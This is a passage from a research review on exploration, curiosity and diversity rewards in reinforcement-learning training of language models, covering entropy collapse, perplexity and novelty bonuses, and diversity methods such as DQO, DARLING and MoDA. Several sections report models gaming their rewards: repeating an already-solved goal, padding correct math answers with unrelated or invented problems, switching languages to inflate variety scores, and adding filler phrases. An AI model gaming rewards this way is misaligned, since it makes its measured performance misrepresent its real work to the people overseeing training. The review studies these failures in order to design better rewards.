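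The differences grew in later rounds. Information-seekers spent less and less time in the random region, while novelty-seekers and surprise-seekers spent more. By the fifth round, over half of the surprise-seekers were still in the region when the researchers stopped them after 3,000 actions. People in the 2-franc group matched none of these patterns, since their searches stayed about the same length.

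That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents had no money to earn and so no reason to return to the goal. When the researchers added the money and fitted the agents to the human data, novelty-seekers reproduced the steady searches fairly well. The researchers excluded agents that took too long or failed to finish, which gives a rough measure of how often they got stuck. They excluded 13% of novelty-seekers, 18% of information-seekers and 35% of surprise-seekers, compared with 10% of people.

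Only the people drew a map, so the comparison is incomplete. The agents keep an explicit table of where each action leads, which the researchers could have scored the same way as the maps. That would show whether a surprise-seeking agent that gets stuck in the random region still has a route out in its table.

### Language models that choose their own goals

The recent studies described here gave language models and people the same tasks, but the models had no curiosity reward, and none of the tasks tested whether the models get stuck on noise. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five models played a game that 175 people had played earlier. Each player could practise brewing any of six potions, each with a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients. After 144 turns, a surprise test covered all six potions.

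People tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them in cycles. Most models behaved differently; GPT-5, for example, usually found one easy recipe and kept brewing it. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves. The table shows the models' averages for the acrobatics version and the averages of people who played the potion version.

| Player | Correct during practice | Correct in the surprise test | Chose the same goal again |
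|---|---|---|---|
| People (potions) | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 25% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 36% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 23% | 94% |
| Centaur | 31% | 14% | 39% |

A player who knows one recipe of six and fails at the rest scores about 17% in the test, so GPT-5 and Qwen3 had learned little more than one recipe. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything, but in the potion game it still spread its choices less evenly than people did.

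Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition reward hacking because the models kept earning positive feedback from a solution they already knew. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed but did not close the gap between practice and test for GPT-5 and Qwen3. GPT-5.4, which played through the same web page as people, often repeated the same goal and ingredients even when they were wrong. It got 27% right in practice and 18% in the test. Newer models may behave differently.

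This failure is close to the opposite of noise-seeking. A surprise-seeking agent would soon stop choosing a solved recipe, whereas GPT-5 kept choosing it. But the game can't show whether these models would be drawn to noise, because every potion has a recipe that a player can learn.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used tasks in which the player repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. When the payoffs stayed stable, models with thinking enabled sought out uncertain options about as much as people did. When the payoffs changed over time, the models explored less effectively than people. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared models and people in an open-ended game where players combine known elements to make new ones. Exploring helps the player succeed in both kinds of task, so neither can distinguish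 exploring out of curiosity from exploring to get a good result.

Learning is also harder to measure in language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* warns that knowledge a model already has from training can be mistaken for something it learned during the task. Molinaro and colleagues partly dealt with this by running another version of their game with invented words, and the models still chose goals differently from people.

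The potion game could test for noise-seeking if it included one potion whose recipe changes at random every turn and another with a fixed recipe that is just as hard to guess at first. A player who avoids both is avoiding difficulty, while one who gives up on only the random potion has noticed that there is nothing to learn from it. People, language models and agents trained with different curiosity rewards could all play, and the surprise test would show what each had learned from the rest of the game.

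## What happens when language models are rewarded for exploring?

Language models can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem, and writes out its reasoning followed by an answer. Each action is a token, a word or piece of a word, which the model draws at random according to the probabilities it gives to its whole vocabulary. The program then pays a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

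A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why the answers narrow

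The entropy of the policy is the model's average surprisal at its own next token. *ENVS* (2026) restates a formula by Ganqu Cui and colleagues for how one small training step changes it:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Here η is the step size, π(a) is the probability of token a, and A(a) is its advantage. If tokens the model already favours also tend to do better than average, the covariance is positive and the entropy falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training with four common algorithms. Each fall in entropy also narrows the range of answers the model learns from in the next step.

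When this goes far enough, the model's answers become nearly identical and its scores stop rising, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on the process: the limit on how much one update can change a probability, the reuse of answers from an older version of the model, and the diversity of the training questions.

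Rare approaches are at the greatest disadvantage, because an approach that never appears in the model's answers cannot earn a reward. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a valid line of reasoning has probability p, a group of G answers contains it with probability at most G·p. With ten answers and p = 0.001, that limit is 1%.

Even when a model finds a rare solution, GRPO may fail to make it more likely. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Training with GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. The trained model solved more theorems than the original when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had several hundred.

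### Paying a model for its own surprise

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this narrowing with curiosity rewards. They first counted visits with hash codes, as Tang and colleagues had done for Atari screens. Most answers fell into the same few cells or neighbouring ones, so the counts were of little use for distinguishing lines of reasoning.

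Their first working bonus is the average surprisal of the T tokens in the model's own answer:

B_actor = −(1/T) · sum over t of log π(oₜ | question, earlier tokens)

This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B_actor)

where α scales the bonus, κ = 3 caps it at a third of the task reward, and the weight ω falls during training.

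The second bonus needs a critic, a network that looks at an unfinished answer and estimates the reward it will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic K output heads and trained each on a different sample of the data. The bonus is the heads' disagreement:

B_critic = standard deviation of V₁, V₂, …, V_K

This method resembles Pathak and colleagues' ensemble of world models, except that the heads predict reward instead of the next observation. The heads' average disagreement fell steadily during training, as it should if the bonus reflects what the model has yet to learn.

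On four sets of mathematics problems, the perplexity bonus raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score with GRPO from 48.2% to 50.6%. With PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic, giving the critic sixteen heads raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two heads added almost nothing. On each of two sets of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the perplexity bonus added 2.5 percentage points, or 12 more correct answers in 480 attempts.

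The gain depended on ending the bonus. When the bonus weight ω stayed constant, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept ω high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappears. A second benefit of the perplexity bonus was that the difference lasted throughout training. Dai and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that, among wrong answers, the confident ones lose the most probability and, among correct answers, the surprising ones gain the most.

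### A television in the vocabulary

An agent in a maze has to find a noisy television before it can get stuck watching it, but a language model can generate improbable observations for itself at any step. Each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads next.

Unlike an ordinary prediction-error reward, the perplexity bonus also rewards acting at random, because it is based on the surprisal of the action instead of its result. A model that draws every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 receives an average bonus of 11.9 per token (in natural logarithms), however long it continues. By contrast, the bonus for repeating one strange phrase would shrink, because training would make the phrase more probable and so less surprising.

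The following example uses invented surprisals, a task reward of 1 or −1, and a bonus of 0.2 times the average surprisal.

| Answer | Average surprisal | Plain bonus | Half the weight | Bonus capped at ⅓ | Bonus only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, routine | 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.3 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −0.94 | −1 |
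| Random tokens | 11.9 | 1.38 | 0.19 | −0.67 | −1 |

With the plain bonus, nonsense scores higher than any correct answer. Halving the bonus's weight makes correct answers score higher again, but if the bonus starts high and decays, the model may learn to write nonsense before the bonus has fallen far enough. Dai and colleagues' cap keeps nonsense far below a correct answer at any weight up to 1, though still above a confident mistake. Only the correctness condition gives nonsense no bonus when wrong answers score −1. If they score 0 instead, the cap also gives it no bonus, because the cap is then a third of zero.

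Even with the cap, a novel wrong answer can get a large advantage on hard questions. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, seven of them routine (−0.94) and one random (−0.67). GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the small difference and gives the random answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. He and colleagues avoid this in their own method by skipping groups in which every answer earned the same task reward. *ExTra* (2026) gives its novelty bonus only to correct answers and adds it after the division.

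A correctness condition can also be exploited, because the checker usually evaluates only the final answer. Suppose a model inserts 100 random tokens into a routine, correct 500-token solution. The average surprisal rises to 2.23 and the reward to 1.45, which is more than the unusual solution receives. Even with the cap added, the padded solution still receives 1.33.

### When entropy explodes

The older remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, scaled by a coefficient, to the training objective. Unlike the perplexity bonus, it doesn't depend on which token the model samples, so it cannot single out a confident mistake.

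A language model can easily raise its entropy by giving a little probability to many unsuitable tokens. If a model is certain of its next token, splitting the probability evenly between two sensible continuations raises the entropy from 0 to 0.69 nats. Keeping 90% on the original token and spreading 10% evenly over 150,000 others raises it to 1.52 nats, more than twice as much. If the model did this at every step, it would have only about a 12% chance of writing 20 tokens without a stray one.

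Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*. Training stayed stable with an entropy coefficient of 0.001, but with 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40. The model's probabilities for the first token had become nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and its solutions had degenerated into largely meaningless strings. Jiang and colleagues suggest a chain reaction in which each odd token makes the next one harder to predict.

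A coefficient tuned on one task may not work on another. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral on training its reasoning models, describes a small model whose entropy fell on mathematics problems despite the bonus. With the same coefficient on a mixture of mathematics and code, entropy rose too much.

Adding an entropy bonus can severely reduce a language model's accuracy. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added one to GRPO in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. The bonus lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.56% to 23.32% for a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 57.43% to 50.40% for a newer one with 14 billion. These were the best scores each run reached at any point in training, so a decline late in training does not explain the drops.

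Other fixes for collapse carry a similar risk. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes explosion as a side effect of existing fixes, including a popular one that lets updates raise a token's probability further than usual.

### Which unlikely words are worth keeping?

Huang and colleagues studied low-probability tokens. Some, such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", can open a new line of reasoning, and GRPO gradually stops the model from using them when it is uncertain. Others, such as "cost" in the middle of an algebra problem, are out of place, but an entropy bonus encourages them along with the useful ones.

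Their method tries to protect only the first kind.

1. At each position, it discards every candidate token with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely one. If the favourite has a probability of 0.9, the cut-off is 0.018.
2. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they sum to one.
3. When training is about to punish a very unlikely token that survived the cut, a penalty discourages the model from driving the surviving tokens' probabilities towards zero.

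The 14-billion-parameter model reached 60.17%, compared with 57.43% for GRPO alone. In the ablations, removing the cut-off made entropy explode and accuracy collapse. When Huang and colleagues instead protected the positions with the highest entropy, accuracy did not improve, and entropy spiked and then collapsed.

Jiang and colleagues proposed a similar remedy but kept the entropy bonus. They computed it only over plausible tokens, at the most uncertain positions in each answer, and aimed for the model's initial entropy instead of the maximum. Average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary entropy bonus with a safe coefficient.

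Both methods use the model's own probabilities to determine what counts as noise. Huang and colleagues found that, among unlikely words, useful ones are on average more probable than irrelevant ones, but they acknowledge that no threshold can separate the two perfectly. Neither method protects an idea to which the model assigns almost no probability, even if the idea is right.

### Rare proofs and unusual representations

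He and colleagues' remedy pays for rarity, but only among correct answers. In a group of G proofs, it ranks them from the most probable (rank 0) to the least, and changes the reward R to

R · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G)

Among 32 proofs, a correct one gets a reward of 0.75 if it was the most probable and 0.99 if it was the least probable. A wrong proof always gets 0.

In one pass through 9,600 theorems, plain GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the rarity reward solved 8,023. But GRPO with two optimisation steps per batch instead of one solved 8,008 without the rarity reward, and 8,065 with it. The rarity reward slightly lowered success with one or two attempts per theorem and raised it with many.

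Ranking proofs by their total probability may be flawed, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one, making a needlessly long proof look rarer than a short one. Dai and colleagues' bonus avoids this by averaging over tokens.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty inside the network. They average the network's final-layer activations over an answer to get a list of numbers h, and pay

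bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + (sum of h hᵀ over the group)

The matrix Σ records which directions the group's answers already cover. If λ = 1 and the group has eight answers, each with an h of length 1, seven pointing in one direction and the eighth at a right angle to it, then each of the seven earns 1/8 and the eighth earns 1/2.

On the 2024 AIME problems, a model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO alone did in 256. Given many attempts, the model trained with GRPO alone did worse than the untrained model, and adding the bonus largely prevented that loss.

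Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure without any training, to pick a varied subset from a large pool of answers. This usually found a correct answer sooner than picking at random, but it could hurt the weakest models. It didn't help when they sampled the pool at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the network's representation without being more likely to be correct, which would be a form of the noisy-television problem.

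In training, the bonus goes to wrong answers as well as correct ones. Σ resets with every batch, so repeating a behavior from earlier batches doesn't reduce the bonus. A trick that appears in one answer per group could therefore keep earning it indefinitely.

### How far the bonuses help now

In 2026, Yang and colleagues retested two of these ideas under matched conditions. One was the representation bonus, and the other was a capped entropy bonus from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), which had reported consistent gains. The table shows the average of ten scores in mathematics and coding.

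| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| With entropy bonus | 55.6 | 66.3 |
| With representation bonus | 57.3 | 69.8 |
| With guided exploration | 58.4 | 72.6 |

The same bonus can add less than one point on one model and nine on another. Even on Qwen3-4B, the representation bonus did not help on every benchmark. It raised single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.9% to 37.3%, but lowered it on MATH, a broader set of problems, from 65.0% to 61.0%.

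On MATH, Yang and colleagues also checked whether the bonuses had made Qwen2.5-7B explore, and found that they improved individual answers without widening the range of approaches. With either bonus, answers grew about 25% longer but varied less in wording and equations than those from plain GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by two to three points, while the share of problems solved within 16 attempts fell slightly.

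Other recent attempts to add novelty directly to the task reward have also failed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a search agent with a bonus for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Training with the bonus expanded the range of questions the agent could solve, but by less than training with the task reward alone. A hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, so the comparison is uneven. The paper also suggests that the original agent's searches were already so varied that the bonus had little to add.

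*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward made results worse. Training separate explorer models to look for novel correct answers worked better. With random network distillation as the novelty measure, this approach averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for the ordinary method and 47.3% for the ordinary method with four times as many training steps. With a novelty measure based on the nearest earlier answers, it averaged only 47.4%, about the same as the ordinary method with longer training.

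### Is novelty the wrong target?

Yang and colleagues' own method, the last row of their table, doesn't pay for novelty at all. A small controller network watches for sentence endings where the model is uncertain, and makes a word such as "however" or "since" more likely to come next. A bonus then rewards reasoning that makes the answer less surprising:

bonus ∝ (surprisal of the answer without the reasoning) − (surprisal with it)

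Rewarding reasoning that makes an answer more predictable is closer to rewarding learning progress than to rewarding surprise. The bonus still needs to be limited to correct answers, because reasoning can make a wrong answer more predictable too. On MATH, giving the bonus to every answer lowered single-attempt accuracy from 65.6% to 64.6%. Letting the controller intervene at every sentence ending, instead of only the uncertain ones, lowered it to 62.1%, and the policy's entropy kept rising as accuracy fell.

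The comparison somewhat favours the guided method, because its controller first learned from another model's worked solutions, which the other methods did not use. Without that training, the guided method scored 64.0% on a single attempt, slightly below both bonus methods, but it still solved more problems within 16 attempts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Experience is the Best Teacher* that intrinsic rewards amount to blind trial and error, because they reward a model for answering differently without indicating what a good answer looks like. In their method, a grader scores each answer against a checklist. The model then sees its best failed attempt and the criteria it missed, and tries again.

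One study compared ways of sampling answers to 500 medical questions, with the same number of attempts for each method. Having the model revise its answers using the criteria they had missed produced the most passing answers. Branching wherever the model was most uncertain did worse than ordinary random sampling. The study attributes this to the size of the vocabulary, which leaves far more ways to branch than a few attempts can cover.

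This experiment tests search by an untrained model, so it doesn't show that a well-controlled curiosity bonus would fail in training. The guided model also had a checklist showing what was missing, which the others lacked. When such a checklist exists, using it is clearly more efficient than relying on chance discoveries. A checklist is less helpful when nobody yet knows what a good answer would contain.

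## What happens when language models are rewarded for varied answers?

Many questions have more than one good answer, but language models trained for quality tend to give the same few. Designers can counter this by adding a diversity reward, which is higher when a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. This can restore much of the lost variety, but a model can also increase its reward by adding irrelevant text to a correct answer.

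### Why the answers are so alike

According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, named only about 18 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times. All six of its answers to a request for a well-received book were *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

Training on a quality reward pushes models towards this. It favours whichever answer scores highest, and nothing in it discourages repetition. Designers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

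(starting probability of y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and the reward for one is 0.01 higher. With β = 0.001, the best policy makes that answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Real training moves toward this policy but doesn't reach it. The reward itself may also be skewed, since *Forty Shades of Blue* cites work that traces lost variety to biases in the preference data behind the reward.

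In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of diversity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same β. Training on quality alone cut the average number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08.

### Measuring variety

The measures that need the least computation compare wording. One is the share of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that are distinct. Others, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score how much two texts overlap. "Tokyo has superb food" and "Visitors eat very well in Tokyo" have no two-word run in common, so a count of two-word runs treats them as completely different. Such counts can also miss a collapse in variety. In Li and colleagues' test, the number of distinct answers fell by more than half, but the share of distinct four-word runs fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

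Embedding distance tracks meaning more closely. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. Texts with similar meanings give arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Irrelevant text also changes an arrow's direction, so a large distance may mean a new idea or a change of subject.

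Averaging the distances adds another weakness, because a set with repeated answers can score higher than a set without any. If distance is one minus the cosine, four answers that form two identical pairs pointing in opposite directions have an average distance of 1.33 over all six pairings. Four answers at right angles to one another average only 1, although none repeats another.

A classifier of meaning learns from pairs of answers that people have labeled as equivalent or not. Li and colleagues' classifier agreed with people on 78% of new pairs, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini did. On the other 22%, a model could earn a reward for a difference that people don't see, or miss one for a difference that they do. Their classifier for mathematics reached 89%, but its labels came from another language model.

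A language model can also judge variety directly. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score batches of answers for variety. The model's explanations show that presentation influenced the scores. It gave credit for phrases such as "Let's denote the total number" on mathematics problems and for formatting on general instructions.

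### Variety as a volume

Chen and colleagues' own method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), rewards a group of answers for the volume it spans.

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, usually four.
2. An embedding network turns each answer into an arrow of length 1.
3. The program fills a square table, L, with the cosine between every pair of arrows.
4. It computes the determinant of L, which is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the arrows as its edges.

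With two answers, the box is a parallelogram. The table has 1 on its diagonal and the cosine c in the other two places, so

det L = 1·1 − c·c = 1 − c²

Two answers score about 0.10 when they are nearly identical (c = 0.95), 0.75 when c = 0.5, and 1 when they are at right angles. In the four-answer example above, the group made of two identical pairs scores 0 because it spans no volume, while the four answers at right angles score 1. The determinant therefore ranks the two groups correctly, unlike the average distance.

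The training objective adds the logarithm of the determinant, multiplied by a weight α, to the quality rewards. Because this logarithm falls towards minus infinity as answers become identical, Chen and colleagues stabilise it by adding 1 to every diagonal entry, written L + I. They then pay each answer for what it adds to the group:

bonus = α · log [ det(L + I) / det(L + I, with this answer left out) ]

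For two answers this is α · log[(4 − c²)/2], which gives 0.41α to a copy and 0.69α to an answer at right angles.

In a simple test, they trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each one 100 times. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the chance that two answers name the same city.

| Reward | Cities named | Most frequent | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo (97) | 94% |
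| Quality and average distance | 4 | New Orleans (48) | 38% |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest (45) | 29% |

The determinant produced the most variety, but its lead over average distance is smaller than it looks from the number of cities, because seven of the eleven came up only once.

### A correct answer followed by something else

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the diversity bonus and a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve each problem first, which earned the correctness reward, and then add irrelevant text that made its answers look different from one another.

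In one problem, the model had to work out how many coins Gretchen has in total if she has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins. It correctly answered 110, then moved on to an unrelated question about the last digits of powers of five.

Adding irrelevant text to answers can raise their bonus, as a calculation with invented cosines shows. Correct solutions to an easy problem look much alike, so suppose two of them have a cosine of 0.95. If different irrelevant endings lower it to 0.5, each answer's bonus rises from 0.44α to 0.63α. Trying a different method might also raise the bonus, but it could introduce a mistake. Adding text after the final answer can't make the answer wrong, because the checker ignores that text.

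Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this trick by multiplying the diversity bonus by a relevance score. The score measured the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer, so that off-topic text would earn a smaller bonus. The model then added text that was only superficially on topic. For example, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks come to five hours, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved that too.

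The hack stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a reward model, a network that rates the whole answer, so irrelevant text could lower the quality reward. They list this dependence on a reward model as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks have only a check of the final answer. They illustrate each version of the hack with one example and don't report how often it occurred.

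With the reward model in place, they compared DQO with other ways of encouraging variety on GSM8K:

| Training | Share of distinct four-word runs | Problems solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, quality only | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| GRPO with an entropy term | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.42 | 91.2% |
| GRPO with a reward for unlikely answers | 0.86 | 80.4% |

Training with the reward for unlikely answers, which He and colleagues designed for finding rare proofs, produced the most varied wording on all four measures but the fewest solved problems. Variety is supposed to help most when a model has several attempts, so much of this variety was evidently useless. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the entropy method produced the most varied wording and the lowest-quality answers.

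DQO did well on both tasks, though it lowered single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K by half a percentage point. Pushing too hard for variety can also make answers worse. When Chen and colleagues added only 0.1 to the diagonal instead of 1, which penalizes near-copies much more heavily, the share of distinct four-word runs on Dolly rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average score of the best of ten answers fell from 8.74 to 6.38.

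### Multiplying quality by variety

Li and colleagues' method, called DARLING, multiplies the two rewards:

reward = quality × (share of the other answers that differ in meaning)

If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two has its quality multiplied by 2/3, and the other two keep their full quality. A mathematics solution with a wrong answer has a quality of 0, so it gets no reward for being different.

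The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model and corrects for length.

| Reward | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality × distinct four-word runs | 3.59 | 53.8% |
| Quality + difference in meaning | 5.23 | 53.2% |
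| Quality × difference in meaning | 5.49 | 55.2% |

DARLING restored the lost variety and also improved quality. On a set of hard prompts, however, its win rate was lower than that of quality-only training (31.1% versus 33.9%), although the margins of error overlap.

Multiplying the two rewards explains little of the gain, because adding them worked nearly as well once Li and colleagues had put them on the same scale. Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation mattered more. That division can magnify noise in the quality scores, and with it left in, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

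A model can still exploit a weak measure of variety when the variety score is multiplied by quality. When Li and colleagues rewarded distinct four-word runs in competition mathematics, the model often switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was. Such text raises the variety score without lowering the quality score of a correct solution. Average single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for quality-only training and 26.9% for DARLING, which measures variety with a classifier of meaning.

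### Paying only correct answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVER, a method that adds a bonus for variety to the correctness reward. DIVER gives the bonus only to correct answers, caps it, and reduces its weight during training.

One version of DIVER uses BLEU to measure overlap in wording between solutions. Another extracts the formulas from each solution and calculates what share of them appear in no other solution to the problem. A solution with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. This measure reflects the method of solution more closely than wording does, but a change of notation could still raise the score, since "x + 30 = 70" and "s = 70 − 30" describe the same step.

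A version that combines both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant designed to encourage exploration. On three tests of other subjects it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%.

The bonus had to be limited to correct answers. When Hu and colleagues gave it for all answers, or only for wrong ones, answers became extremely long and accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore the accuracy, so the extra length wasn't the cause of the drop.

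Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever weight the bonus is given. The theorem can't apply to the bonus as they define it, because over a whole answer the bonus adds up to the variety of the finished text. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and has a variety of 0.1, while a wrong answer earns 0 and has a variety of 0.9. With a bonus weight of 2, the correct answer earns 1.2 and the wrong one earns 1.8. The three restrictions protect against this, although a correct answer can still earn a capped bonus for irrelevant text.

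### A quality gate with penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer under six numbered roles. The prompt gives only the role's number, as in "You are role 1", and the model learns on its own how the roles should differ. Without a role, it gives a single ordinary answer.

1. Before training, a reward model scores five answers to each prompt from the original model.
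2. The program sets a threshold for that prompt, equal to the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average.
3. During training, the model answers under all six roles. An answer that reaches the threshold earns a diversity reward, based on its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five.
4. Penalties apply to answers that are too long, are in the wrong language, or contain formatting errors or role labels.

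If the original answers scored 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer that scores below 3.5 earns no reward for being different. Measuring distance to the nearest answer also stops a model from earning this reward by forming two distant clusters, since an answer with an exact copy in the group has a distance of zero.

The MoDA paper compared several rewards by testing accuracy on seven general benchmarks while the model answered under its roles. It also measured embedding distance on open-ended prompts.

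| Reward | Accuracy | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.13 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.99 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| MoDA | 71.6% | 0.26 |

Almost all of the answers with the greatest distances were wrong. A plain sum did fairly well with a small weight on diversity but collapsed with a larger one, while MoDA remained accurate with a weight of 100. A version with only one role reached 69.9% accuracy and a distance of 0.24, so the roles seem to matter less than the gate.

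With longer training, MoDA raised the distance from 0.13 to 0.48, and average accuracy on the general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. However, accuracy was measured in the ordinary mode, without roles, so it doesn't reflect the quality of the varied answers.

Direct ratings of the varied answers were mixed. In a test of scientific hypotheses, the distance rose from 0.14 to 0.55 while quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80. On NoveltyBench, a collection of open-ended prompts, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47. When the model reasoned before answering, the distance on that benchmark rose to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

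The gate is also limited by its reward model, which favoured long answers. GLM-4-9B, another model trained with the same method, learned to open with needless phrases such as "As a model...". Removing them raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training.

### Variety of ideas or of wording?

Repeated attempts at math problems can test for variety without measuring it directly. Rewording a failed solution doesn't make it correct, so a model that solves more problems given many attempts is probably trying more approaches. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 61.0% of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% when trained for quality alone. Part of this gain comes from better single attempts, but the gain grows from 3.5 percentage points with one attempt to 7.6 with 128.

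Open-ended questions have no such test, and human judgements are scarce. Chen and colleagues asked people to compare DQO with ordinary training on 18 prompts, with four answers from each model. A score of 1 meant DQO's answers were clearly more diverse, and 0.5 meant a tie. The average was 0.66, and DQO scored above 0.5 on 17 of the 18 prompts. People noticed a difference, but they weren't asked to distinguish different ideas from different phrasing.

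Chen and colleagues describe these ratings as highly correlated with the model judge's, but the correlation across their published scores is moderate, at about 0.41. The judge and the people usually both rated DQO as more diverse, but the judge's scores poorly predicted how large people thought the difference was on a given prompt.

DARLING's count of distinct answers is more closely linked to human judgement because it comes from a classifier trained on people's labels. But the classifier that supplied the training reward learned from the same labels, so both classifiers may make some of the same mistakes. A model that exploited those shared mistakes in training would also score well in the test.

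Individual answers suggest that some of the variety is real. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but it included a long justification each time despite the user's instruction. The two Bellroy answers differ mainly in these justifications.

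### Poems and stories in 2026

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. The poems covered 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

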